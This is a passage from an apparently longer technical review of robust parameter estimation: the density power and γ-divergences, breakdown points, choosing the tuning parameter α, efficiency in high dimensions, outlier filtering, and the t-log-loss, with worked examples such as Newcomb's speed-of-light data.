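For a normal mean, minimizing the loss means maximizing Σ exp(−α(xᵢ − μ)²/2) over μ. This sum is proportional to a kernel density estimate with normal bumps of width 1/√α. The estimate of the mean is the location of the highest peak, and every other peak is another root. This is smoothing again, in a sense, but the width depends only on α (it is 2 here) and does not have to shrink as the sample grows.

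### Light and fruit flies

Basu, Harris and colleagues tried the method on two data sets with obvious gross errors. One contains 66 measurements that the astronomer Simon Newcomb made in 1882 of the time light takes to travel about 7.4 kilometres. Statisticians usually list them as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds. Sixty-four of the deviations lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. Fitting a normal model by maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 10.66, while the density power divergence with α = 0.1 gives 5.39.

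Maximum likelihood without the two low values gives 5.04, so α = 0.1 removes most but not all of their effect. Some remains because the measurement of −2, which lies five and a half standard deviations from the centre, still has about a fifth of the weight of a measurement at the centre. The measurement of −44 has about a ten-thousandth of that weight.

The other example uses the number of daughters with a lethal mutation for each of 34 male fruit flies. The counts are 23 zeros, 7 ones, 3 twos and a single 91. The model is a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events and has the mean as its only parameter.

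| Method | Estimated Poisson mean |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, all 34 counts | 3.059 |
| α = 0.1, all 34 counts | 0.392 |
| Maximum likelihood without the 91 | 0.394 |

A mean of 3.059 describes none of the flies well, since 33 of the 34 counts are below it and the other is 91. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.392 gives the value 91 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁷. With α = 0.1, the weight on this point is that probability raised to the power 0.1, or about 10⁻¹⁸, so even a small α leaves the point with almost no influence.

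In both cases, anyone who looked at the data would notice the outliers, and the method does what a careful analyst would do by hand. In larger models, nobody can inspect each observation, so the automatic weights are more useful but also harder to check.

### Breakdown

For a normal mean with known variance, the breakdown point is 1/2 for every positive α if the bad data come from the same family of distributions as the good data but with a distant centre. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*. If all the bad values coincide instead, they form a sharper peak than the good data, and a smaller share of them is enough to break the estimate. Comparing the heights of the two peaks gives a limit of 1/(1 + √(1 + α)), which is 41 percent at α = 1 and 47 percent at α = 0.25.

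When the standard deviation is also unknown, the 1998 result is α/(1 + α)^(3/2). Jana, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator*, describe it as the breakdown point for estimating both parameters at once. Its value is 0.087 at α = 0.1, 0.179 at α = 0.25, 0.272 at α = 0.5 and 0.354 at α = 1.

The formula corresponds to bad data that all have the same value. Suppose a share ε of the observations equals m. Put the model's mean at m and let its standard deviation σ shrink to zero. The density at m grows like 1/σ, and the density at every other observation goes to zero. The loss then approaches

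(2πσ²)^(−α/2) [1/√(1 + α) − (1 + 1/α) ε]

If ε is greater than α/(1 + α)^(3/2), the bracket is negative and the loss falls without limit as σ shrinks, so the best fit is an infinitely narrow spike at m.

Under the log-loss, the other observations prevent such a collapse because their losses grow without limit as the spike narrows. Under a bounded loss, they no longer prevent it, because the loss from neglecting each observation has a maximum. Only the correction term ∫ f^(1+α), which grows as the model becomes more concentrated, prevents the collapse. Without this term, a single observation would be enough to cause it.

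Kuchibhotla and colleagues derive the same threshold for ordinary samples. Each observation makes up 1/n of the data, so n must exceed (1 + α)^(3/2)/α. A normal model with unknown mean and variance therefore needs at least 12 observations at α = 0.1 and 6 at α = 0.25. Nine values in the ten-point sample coincide, so the fitted variance would collapse at any α up to 1 and has to be held fixed.

Rounded data can exceed the threshold even when they contain no errors. Seven of Newcomb's 66 measurements (10.6 percent) are exactly 28, which is above the limit of 8.7 percent for α = 0.1, so strictly speaking the estimate of 5.39 is only a local minimum. This is harmless in practice, because the spike at 28 has a lower loss only when σ is below about 10⁻¹⁵, and no sensible search would include values that small.

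The guarantee improves if the bad data are less concentrated. Roy and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is at least α/(1 + α) for a wide range of models, provided that ∫ k^(1+α) for the contaminating density k is no larger than ∫ f^(1+α) for the model density f as the model's parameters approach their limits. This bound is 0.2 at α = 0.25 and 0.5 at α = 1. A set of identical values violates the condition, which is why the 1998 figures can be lower.

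The density power divergence may not be the best way to get this protection. In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger family of divergences for the lowest worst-case variance at a required breakdown point. The density power divergence belongs to that family but is not in general optimal.

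### How large should α be?

Basu, Harris and colleagues recommend values of α between 0.1 and 0.25, where estimates of a normal mean keep at least 94 percent efficiency and estimates of a standard deviation at least 89 percent. They advise against α above 1 because efficiency is unacceptably low there. If data contained Hampel's 5 to 10 percent of gross errors and the errors all fell at the same point, α = 0.1 could fail at the upper end of that range, while α = 0.25 would leave a comfortable margin. Later methods choose α from the data.

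The simulations by Basu, Basu and Jones show how the best value of the tuning parameter depends on the share of bad data. They drew samples of 50 survival times from an exponential distribution with mean 0.2, then replaced some of them with draws from an exponential distribution with mean 0.67. About 10 percent of the times were incomplete. The table gives the mean squared error of maximum likelihood divided by that of the density power divergence, so a value above 1 means the density power divergence had the smaller error.

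| α | No bad data | 5% bad | 10% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.51 |

These bad values are moderate, and many lie among the good data, so the gains are much smaller than in the fruit-fly example. With 5 percent bad data, α = 0.5 is clearly worse than maximum likelihood, and α = 1 does not beat maximum likelihood until more than 10 percent of the data are bad. A large α is therefore a poor default when the data may be nearly clean.

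The three authors also tried bad data with a mean of 0.067, less than the true mean. An exponential density is highest at zero, so these observations lie where the model's density is high and get large weights. The density power divergence generally did no better than maximum likelihood, and with a large α and many bad values it did much worse. The method protects only against errors that are improbable under the model. When bad data fall where the density is high, reducing the weight of the other observations increases the influence of the bad ones.

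### Regression

In a regression, each observation yᵢ has its own model density fᵢ, for example a normal distribution centred on the prediction for that observation's inputs. As Jana and colleagues explain, the extension averages the divergences over the observations, so the loss is

(1/n) Σ [∫ fᵢ^(1+α) dy − (1 + 1/α) fᵢ(yᵢ)^α]

With normal errors, an observation with residual e has the weight exp(−αe²/(2σ²)). Statisticians have since used this version for logistic, Poisson and nonlinear regression, among others.

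The weight depends on the inputs only through the residual. In linear regression, the score for a coefficient is proportional to the residual times the input, so a point with an extreme input and a residual of one standard deviation still has a very large influence. If the residual grows with the input, however, the weight falls much faster than the score rises, so the influence approaches zero.

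Logistic regression benefits more clearly. Under Pregibon's method, the influence of a badly misclassified point grew like √|x|. The density power loss multiplies the point's score by p^α, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed label. As the input x moves farther into the wrong region, p falls exponentially while the score grows only in proportion to |x|, so the weighted score goes to zero for any positive α.

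### Changing the scale of the data

Unlike maximum likelihood, the density power divergence can give different answers for incomes and their logarithms, even when the model changes to match. Basu, Basu and Jones note that its estimates carry over correctly only under linear transformations, such as a change from minutes to hours.

Transforming the data changes their density. If y = h(x), the density of y is the density of x divided by |h′(x)|, where h′ is the derivative of h. Under the log-loss, this factor only adds a constant to each observation's loss, which does not affect the fit. Under the density power loss, it multiplies the observation's weight by |h′(x)|^(−α). A linear transformation multiplies all the weights by the same number, but any other transformation changes some weights more than others.

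Suppose the logarithms of some incomes follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and one value lies 10 units above the centre on the logarithmic scale. At α = 0.25, its weight relative to a value at the centre is 0.0000037 if we analyse the logarithms. If we analyse the incomes themselves, the relative weight is smaller by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12. For a value 10 units below the centre, analysing the incomes makes the relative weight about 12 times larger. Analysing incomes therefore gives more protection against high outliers and less against low ones.

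An analyst therefore has to choose a scale as well as α, and the divergence does not determine which scale is right. Counts and categories do not have this problem, because relabelling the outcomes leaves their probabilities unchanged.

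## 2001 to 2026: rescaling, parameter choice and many dimensions

### A large share of outliers

Distant outliers get almost no weight in the 1998 estimating equation, but they still count towards n. If they make up 30 percent of the data, the average of f(xᵢ)^α u(xᵢ) over all observations is only about 70 percent of its average over the good observations, while the integral on the other side of the equation is not reduced. This biases the estimate of the standard deviation, but not the estimate of a normal mean with known variance, for which the integral is zero.

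Suppose the good data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers are so distant and scattered that the model gives them practically no density. With unlimited data, the density power divergence gives these estimates of the standard deviation:

| α | 10% outliers | 30% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.32 |

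Increasing α, the natural response to more outliers, makes this bias worse. In *Comparison of two robust Bayes estimations using the divergence under heavy contamination*, Nakagawa and Hashimoto mention that the bias grows with the share of outliers and that the estimates of scale are poor.

Michael Windham had already published a method without this bias in 1995. It also weights each observation by f(xᵢ)^α, but rescales the weights to sum to one, so an observation without weight drops out completely. The weighting also distorts the good data. It shrinks the variance of a standard normal sample from 1 to 1/(1 + α), for example, because it favours the centre. Windham therefore weights the model in the same way, and looks for the parameters at which the two weighted averages of the score agree:

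Σ f(xᵢ)^α u(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ)^α = ∫ f^(1+α) u dx / ∫ f^(1+α) dx

In 2001 Jones, Hjort, Harris and Basu, who had introduced the density power divergence, showed that Windham's equation also comes from a divergence, and put the two methods in one family. Its loss is

ψ(∫ f^(1+α) dx)/(1 + α) − ψ((1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)^α)/α, where ψ(x) = (x^φ − 1)/φ

When φ = 1, this loss is the density power loss, up to scale and a constant. As φ approaches 0, ψ becomes the logarithm and the loss leads to Windham's equation. The comparison found that the two methods performed similarly, though the 1998 method had some advantages.

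The logarithmic version became popular after Fujisawa and Eguchi showed in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination* (2008) how well it works on data with many outliers. It is now usually called the γ-divergence, after their symbol for α.

### Why the γ-divergence has a small bias

Let a share 1 − ε of the data come from the target density p and a share ε from another density q. In a large sample, the average of f(xᵢ)^α is close to

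(1 − ε) ∫ p f^α dx + ε ∫ q f^α dx

If the model gives the outliers almost no density, the second term is practically zero. The logarithm of what remains is log(1 − ε) + log ∫ p f^α dx, so the loss is the clean-data loss minus (1/α) log(1 − ε), as *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) sets out. That extra term does not depend on the model, so the minimum stays where it was. In the density power loss, the factor 1 − ε multiplies only one of the two terms, which changes the balance between them.

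This argument does not require ε to be small. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) contrasts the argument with the influence function, which predicts the bias only when there are few outliers. *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence* (2016) extends the result to regression. *Normalized estimating equation for robust parameter estimation* (Fujisawa, 2013) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, rescaling the weights keeps the bias near zero even with many outliers. It also gives examples where equations without rescaling do not keep the bias near zero.

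The condition on the outliers is strict. If they follow a normal distribution with variance 1 centred a units from the model's mean, then ∫ q f^α is smaller than the same integral for well-fitted data by a factor of exp(−αa²/(2(1 + α))). At α = 0.25 this factor is 0.00005 for a = 10 but 0.08 for a = 5, which is too large to ignore when there are many outliers. The condition must also hold for every parameter value considered, and it fails for a model centred on the outliers, which gives them high density. The argument therefore guarantees a minimum near the target, but that minimum may not be the lowest. If most of the data are outliers with the same shape as the good data, the lowest minimum is at the outliers.

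In *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013) estimate the share of outliers by replacing f in the density power loss with cf, where c is a free constant. The best c is the average of f(xᵢ)^α divided by ∫ f^(1+α) dx, which is close to 1 − ε when the outliers are distant and the model is correct. Substituting this c back into the loss gives a criterion with the same minimum as the γ-divergence. So the γ-divergence amounts to a density power divergence that lets the model account for only part of the data.

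### What the γ-divergence gives up

For a normal mean with known variance, the two divergences give the same estimate. For the standard deviation, the γ-divergence is slightly less efficient at α = 0.25 (88.5 percent compared with 88.8) and clearly less efficient at α = 1 (43 percent compared with 54).

It also loses the protection against collapse. If both the mean and the standard deviation σ of a normal model are unknown, the mean can sit on any single observation while σ shrinks to zero. The γ-divergence loss then behaves like log(σ)/(1 + α) and falls without limit, however large the sample. With the density power loss, this can happen only in very small samples or when many values coincide. For 100 standard normal observations and α = 0.25, the collapsed fit has a lower γ-divergence loss than the sensible one only when σ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a search that starts from a reasonable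 estimate is unlikely to find it. At α = 1 the threshold is 0.0002, which is less reassuring.

A similar failure affects exponential distributions. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2020), in *Unbiased Estimation Equation under f-Separable Bregman Distortion Measures*, note that one value very close to zero can give the loss a wrong global minimum. If one of 50 observations from an exponential distribution with mean 1 is replaced by 0.0001, the loss at α = 1 is about 0.35 near the true mean and −0.19 near a mean of 0.0002. In this example, the problem does not arise at α = 0.25 or with the density power loss.

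There is no strong reason to consider only these two divergences. In the 2026 search by Roy and colleagues, the optimal divergence always belongs to an extended version of the 2001 family. The best φ depends on the required breakdown point and the family's other parameters, but not on the model or the type of contamination. Most applications still use one of the two familiar divergences. For example, *Robust estimation via γ-divergence for diffusion processes* (2026) applies the γ-divergence to random paths observed over time.

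### Choosing α from the data

Warwick (2002), in *Selecting tuning parameters in minimum distance estimators*, blames the lack of a good way to choose tuning parameters for the rare use of these methods. With a bad value, they can do worse than simpler alternatives. Warwick and Jones published a solution in 2005. For each α on a grid, they estimate the mean squared error of the estimate as

(θ̂_α − θ_P)² + V_α/n

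and choose the α that makes it smallest. Here θ̂_α is the estimate obtained with α, V_α is its estimated large-sample variance per observation, and θ_P is a pilot estimate, which stands in for the unknown true value. The first term therefore estimates the squared bias. With several parameters, the criterion adds up their errors.

The pilot has to resist outliers, or the first term would favor estimates distorted by them. Warwick and Jones used the estimate with α = 1. Ghosh and Basu later preferred α = 0.5 because it is more efficient, as *Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) explains. The choice matters because the final estimates can depend heavily on the pilot. In an earlier study of product lifetimes, they stayed very close to whatever pilot was used, according to *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime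 distributions* (2022).

Estimating a normal mean with known variance shows why. On clean data every α gives an unbiased estimate, so the best choice is α = 0. But the pilot estimate has random error, and the criterion counts any distance from it as bias. With α = 1 as the pilot, n times the criterion averages 1.54 at both α = 0 and α = 1, but 1.29 near α = 0.4. The rule therefore tends to pick α near 0.4 even without outliers. With α = 0.5 as the pilot, it tends to pick about 0.22.

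In 2021, Basak, Basu and Jones proposed fixing this by using the chosen estimate as the next pilot and repeating until the choice stops changing. In many models, all the robust pilots they tried led to the same final value. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) still uses this procedure, with a starting value of 0.5. It applies the criterion to the logarithms of two failure rates because the larger rate could otherwise dominate the sum of errors.

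Another approach needs no pilot at all. Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, start from the negative of an observation's density power loss, scaled so that it approaches the log-likelihood (apart from a constant) for small α:

D(x) = f(x)^α/α − ∫ f^(1+α) dx/(1 + α)

They treat D as the logarithm of a density that need not integrate to one, fit the parameters for each α, and choose the α with the smallest value of

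(1/n) Σ [2D″(xᵢ) + D′(xᵢ)²]

This quantity, the Hyvärinen score, uses derivatives with respect to the observation, so a normalising constant would drop out. *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021) explains that a closely related criterion approximates the Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. The method also avoids Warwick and Jones's variance formula, which is hard to obtain for models with many parameters or a penalty on parameter size.

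Sugasawa and Yonekura compared the rules on 5,000 simulated samples from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, after adding 7 to some of the values. Both Warwick-Jones rules started from α = 0.5. The errors below are root mean squared errors of the estimated mean, in hundredths.

| Share of outliers | Error, α = 0.1 | Error, α = 0.3 | Error, α = 0.5 | Error, iterated rule | Error, score-based rule |
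|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.2 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 44.7 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 15% | 82.6 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

On clean data, the original Warwick-Jones rule chose an average α of 0.21, close to the 0.22 calculated above. The iterated version averaged 0.16 and the score-based rule 0.09. With 15 percent outliers, all three averages were between 0.25 and 0.30. These differences in α hardly affected the errors, and a fixed α of 0.3 did almost as well as any rule. A fixed α of 0.1, however, was a serious mistake, because with 15 percent outliers its nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true mean in only 0.1 percent of samples.

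For Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light, the score-based rule gives α = 0.09 and the iterated rule gives 0.23. Sugasawa and Yonekura consider 0.23 too high for data with only two outliers, but the two fitted curves are almost the same. They also applied their rule to a regression for Boston house prices with a penalty on the coefficients, where the variance formula is not readily available. It gave α = 0.16, and the coefficients were similar to those at α = 0.5 but very different from those at α = 0.

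Counts need a different version of the score, because one cannot differentiate with respect to a variable that takes only whole-number values. *Exponential-polynomial divergence based inference for nondestructive one-shot devices under progressive stress model* (2025) adapts the score to discrete data, and *Inequality Constrained Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation in Panel Count Data* (2025) uses a generalised form for repeated counts. In simulations of devices that work only once, *Power divergence approach for one-shot device testing under competing risks* (2020) found that the Warwick-Jones rule gave a larger α as contamination increased, and that a moderate pilot worked best. For neural networks, *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, by Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), adjusts the parameter of a robust loss during training instead of fixing it beforehand.

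### What the data cannot reveal

None of these rules can identify outliers without assumptions, because different combinations of good and bad data can have exactly the same distribution. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.28 overlap so much that 10 percent of suitably placed outliers in each can make them identical. The outliers added to each distribution go where the other has the higher density.

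No amount of the resulting data is enough to tell whether the target mean is 0 or 0.28, so every estimate is wrong by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. The median achieves this limit, since 10 percent contamination moves it by at most 0.14 in a large sample.

Assumptions about the outliers can rule out one of the explanations. The γ-divergence relies on the assumption that outliers lie where the model's density is negligible, and the Warwick-Jones rule relies on the assumption that the pilot estimate is close to the true value.

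### Efficiency in many dimensions

The efficiency figures for α = 0.25 look modest partly because they describe single numbers. Suppose each observation is a list of p numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean, where the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The density power divergence then multiplies the variance of each coordinate's estimated mean by

(1 + α²/(1 + 2α))^(p/2 + 1)

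At α = 0.25 the expression in the outer brackets is 1.042. The efficiency is therefore 94 percent for p = 1, about 78 percent for p = 10 and about 12 percent for p = 100. With 100 coordinates, the method needs eight times as many observations as maximum likelihood for the same precision. The γ-divergence has the same efficiency, because it gives the same estimate here.

The loss of efficiency comes from uneven weights among good observations. The squared distance of an observation from the centre has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(2p). The observation's log-weight is −α/2 times this squared distance, so the log-weight has a standard deviation of α√(p/2), or 1.8 for p = 100. Good observations then often differ sixfold in weight, so a minority of them determines the estimate.

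Bad observations near the centre can also cause problems. In 100 dimensions, good observations lie about 10 units from the mean and practically never within 2 units, although the density is highest at the mean. A bad observation at distance 2 has about 160,000 times the weight of a typical good one, and an influence of about 106,000, compared with 2 under maximum likelihood. Filling in missing measurements with rough averages could produce such points.

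The relevant dimension is that of the observation, not the number of parameters. In a regression that predicts one number with normal errors, the coefficient estimates keep 94 percent efficiency at α = 0.25 however many coefficients there are, provided the sample is large enough for the asymptotic approximation to hold.

### Breakdown in many dimensions

Rousseeuw showed in 1985 that the breakdown point of many M-estimators falls as the dimension p rises. If they estimate the centre and spread together and respond consistently to linear changes of coordinates, their breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1), which is 9 percent for p = 10 and 1 percent for p = 100. Roy and colleagues (2023) contrast this with their bound of α/(1 + α) for the density power divergence, which does not depend on p. The breakdown point of 1/2 for the centre alone, which holds if the outliers belong to the same family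 as the good data, does not depend on p either.

Besides limiting how concentrated the outliers may be, their theorem assumes that the good data follow the model. It also assumes that the outliers move away from every distribution with ordinary parameter values, and that a model with extreme parameter values no longer overlaps with the good data. The integral ∫ f^(1+α) must stay bounded over all the models, and so must the same integral for the outliers' density. This excludes identical outliers and models whose spread shrinks to zero.

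These exclusions matter more as the dimension grows. Repeating the earlier calculation for a spike with an unknown covariance matrix shows that identical outliers cause a collapse when their share of the data exceeds α/(1 + α)^(p/2 + 1). At α = 0.25 and p = 100, three identical observations in a million are enough. A single observation is a share 1/n of the data, so a sample needs at least about 350,000 observations for the loss to have a lower bound.

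A smaller α restores the efficiency but weakens the guarantee:

| Dimensions | Efficiency at α = 0.25 | Share of identical outliers that causes collapse at α = 0.25 | α that keeps 94% efficiency | Guarantee α/(1 + α) for that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 18% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10 | 78% | 6.6% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.0003% | 0.036 | 3.5% |

These efficiencies are for estimating the mean when the covariance matrix is known. To keep them constant as the number of dimensions p grows, α must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√p, and the guarantee shrinks with it. The guarantee is independent of dimension only if α is fixed, and in 100 dimensions a fixed α would lose most of the efficiency.

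The results are more favourable for predictions of a single number. Jana and colleagues extended the breakdown analysis to observations that are independent but have different distributions, as in regression. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) prove a breakdown point of 50 percent for neural networks with one numerical output, for every α above 0 and up to 1. By contrast, training with the absolute error has a breakdown point of zero if outliers can also have extreme inputs.

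Ghosh and Jana assume that the good data follow the network's model and that the logarithm of the error density is strictly concave, as it is for normal errors. The 50 percent figure also applies to the parameters that minimize the loss, whereas their training algorithm is proven only to reach a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged to first order. This point may be a worse solution.

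### Filtering as an alternative

In many dimensions, some outliers cannot be detected by any loss that depends only on the density of each observation. Suppose 10 percent of the data in 100 dimensions lie at distance 10 from the centre, all in the same direction. Each outlier has the same density under the target distribution as a typical good observation, so the density power loss gives both the same weight, even though the outliers together shift the mean by 1.

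In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and colleagues published an algorithm that finds such outliers by looking at all the data together. For normal data with known variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove observations that lie unusually far out in that direction, and start again.

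This works because outliers cannot shift the mean much without increasing the variance. To shift the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the data must lie about δ/ε away from it on average, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance is about 10 in the direction of the outliers and 1 in all others.

If a share ε of the data is bad, the worst-case error of the coordinate-by-coordinate median and of standard M-estimators is of order ε√p, where p is the number of dimensions. The filter's worst-case error is of order ε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. For ε = 0.1 and p = 100, outliers can shift each coordinate's median by 0.14 and so the whole estimate by 1.4, whereas the unavoidable error is 0.14. The filter's bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a comparable figure.

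The filter requires an estimate of how much the good data vary in each direction, or an upper limit on it, and on the order of p/ε² observations, about 10,000 in the example. The original algorithms estimate means and covariances, while a density power loss applies to any model with a density. In 2019 Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues extended filtering to general training problems by applying it to the gradients of the loss instead of the data. Filtering is the better-founded method for coordinated outliers in many dimensions.

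### Computing the integral

Both divergences contain ∫ f^(1+α) dx. This integral has a simple formula for a normal distribution because raising a normal density to a power gives a constant times another normal density. But for a mixture such as 0.7f₁ + 0.3f₂ with α = 0.25, raising the sum to the power 1.25 does not give separate terms to integrate. At α = 1, the square expands into products of pairs of components, and each product has a known integral if the components are normal. A density defined by a neural network generally has no such formula at any positive α.

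The correction term vanishes for some combinations of loss and model. Kobayashi and Watanabe found such combinations for a class of distributions for positive numbers that includes the gamma distribution, but these cases are exceptions. In classification, the integral is a sum over the possible classes and is easy to compute.

For other models, one can estimate the integral's gradient by sampling, as in Okuno's method from the previous section. The estimate is correct on average, so stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps along noisy gradients, can use it directly.

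The γ-divergence is harder to handle this way. Its gradient divides ∫ f^(1+α) u by ∫ f^(1+α), and the ratio of two noisy averages is generally biased even if each average is unbiased. It also divides by the average of f(xᵢ)^α over the data, which causes the same problem when each step uses only a small batch. Sugasawa and Yonekura give an equivalent loss that is a sum over observations. This removes the second ratio, but the loss still contains a power of the integral.

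Sampling also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. For a normal model with α = 0.25, an estimate of ∫ f^(1+α) from ten draws has a relative standard error of about 5 percent in one dimension and 80 percent in a hundred. Reducing the error to 5 percent in a hundred dimensions would take nearly 3,000 draws at every step.

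## 1988 to 2011: the t-logarithm and the t-log-loss

The integral in the density power loss is hard to compute for many models. Leaving it out gives, up to scale and a constant, the t-log-loss, −log_t p(x), which depends only on the probability of the observed outcome. This loss is as easy to compute as the log-loss and has an upper limit for probabilities, but the true probabilities no longer minimize its expected value. The function log_t comes from statistical physics, where it was used for a purpose unrelated to outliers.

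### From physics to estimation

A physical system with W equally likely states has entropy log W. If its N particles are independent, W grows exponentially with N, so the entropy is proportional to N, as thermodynamics requires. Strong correlations between the particles can restrict the system so much that W grows only like N². The entropy then grows like 2 log N, which is much too slow to be proportional to N.

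In 1988 the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed an entropy with an adjustable parameter. For W equally likely states it equals the t-logarithm of W:

log_t(W) = (W^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t)

As t approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary logarithm. At t = 0.5 and W = N², it equals 2(N − 1), so the entropy again grows in proportion to N. In *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) use a similar example to explain the theory, and list gravitating systems and turbulent flows among its original motivations.

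The formula was older. Ferrari and Yang (2010), in *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation*, credit the entropy to Havrda and Charvát, who published it in 1967, and point out that statisticians already used log_t as the Box-Cox transformation of data. Jan Naudts later generalized log_t by defining, for any positive increasing function φ, a logarithm with slope 1/φ(x) at x. Setting φ(x) = x gives the ordinary logarithm, and φ(x) = x^t gives log_t.

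The inverse of log_t is the t-exponential:

exp_t(x) = [1 + (1 − t)x]^(1/(1−t))

When t is below 1, exp_t is zero wherever the bracket is negative. When t is above 1, it falls towards zero as a negative power of |x| as x becomes very negative, much more slowly than the ordinary exponential. For example, exp(−13.8) is about 0.000001, but exp_t(−13.8) at t = 1.5 is 0.016.

The normal distribution belongs to an exponential family. Replacing exp with exp_t in the formula for an exponential family gives a t-exponential family. Ding, Vishwanathan and Qi explain in *t-divergence Based Approximate Inference* that Student t-distributions belong to t-exponential families. The Student t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resisted the outlier in the ten-point sample, has t = 4/3.

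One can therefore use these functions against outliers by putting log_t with t below 1 into the loss, or exp_t with t above 1 into the model.

### A loss with an upper limit

For a probability p, the t-log-loss is

−log_t p = (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t) = (1 − p^α)/α

Since p^α is never negative, the loss never exceeds 1/α, or 1/(1 − t).

| Probability of what happened | Log-loss (t = 1) | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0 |
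|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.69 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 7.49 | 1.998 | 0.999999 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling a probability no longer always lowers the loss by the same amount. At t = 0.5, doubling it from one half to one lowers the loss by 0.59, while doubling it from one in a million to two in a million lowers the loss by only 0.0008. A model therefore gains almost nothing from fitting a very improbable observation slightly better. Machine-learning researchers later reintroduced the same loss under the name generalized cross-entropy.

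The minus sign in the t-log-loss, −log_t p, has to stay outside the logarithm because −log_t p equals log_t(1/p) only at t = 1. Tsallis's entropy is the average of log_t(1/p). At t = 0.5 and p = 0.000001, −log_t p is 1.998, but log_t(1/p) is 1,998. A value of t below 1 therefore gives rare events more weight in the entropy and less in the loss.

The t-logarithm of a product is also not the sum of the t-logarithms of its factors. Two independent events with probability 0.01 each have a total loss of 3.6 at t = 0.5, but the same two events treated as one observation with probability 0.0001 have a loss of 1.98. The log-loss is 9.21 either way. Anyone who uses the t-log-loss must therefore decide what counts as one observation.

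### Densities

A probability density can exceed 1, and the t-log-loss is then negative. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 has a density of 39.9 at its centre, which gives a loss of −10.6 at t = 0.5. The density at the centre grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so the loss has no lower limit. The t-log-loss also lacks the correction term of the density power loss, so a normal model with unknown mean and variance can collapse onto a single observation. Zecchin, Park and colleagues exclude this case in *Robust PACm* by assuming that all the model's densities stay below a fixed number, as they do for a normal model with fixed variance.

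A bounded loss does not guarantee bounded influence either. Influence depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, −p^α u, where u is the score. This derivative stays bounded only if p^α falls fast enough to offset any growth in the score, as it does for the mean of a normal distribution.

A point's loss at α = 0.5 is always below 2, but in linear regression its influence still grows with its input if its residual stays the same.

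Zecchin and colleagues write the same derivative as p^(−t) times the derivative of p. The factor p^(−t) increases as the observation becomes less probable, but more slowly than the factor 1/p in the log-loss derivative. For the mean of a normal distribution, the derivative of p approaches zero fast enough that the product does too.

### Maximum Lq-likelihood

Ferrari and Yang proposed estimating parameters by minimizing the total t-log-loss, and called the method maximum Lq-likelihood because they write q for t. *Tilting maximum Lq-Likelihood estimation for extreme values drawing on block maxima* (2018) also credits Hasegawa and Arita, who introduced it independently in 2009. The estimate solves

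Σ f(xᵢ)^(1−t) u(xᵢ) = 0

This is the estimating equation of the density power divergence without the integral. The integral is zero when we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, so the two methods agree in that case.

For most other parameters the missing integral causes a bias that more data cannot remove. Ferrari and Yang show that if t is fixed and the model is an exponential family in its standard form, the estimate approaches the true parameter divided by t. For an exponential distribution, this makes the estimated rate too high by a factor of 1/t, the same bias as in the earlier example without the integral. For a normal distribution, the mean is right but the estimated variance approaches t times the true one. (The paper prints √t for the covariance matrix, which conflicts with its own general rule.)

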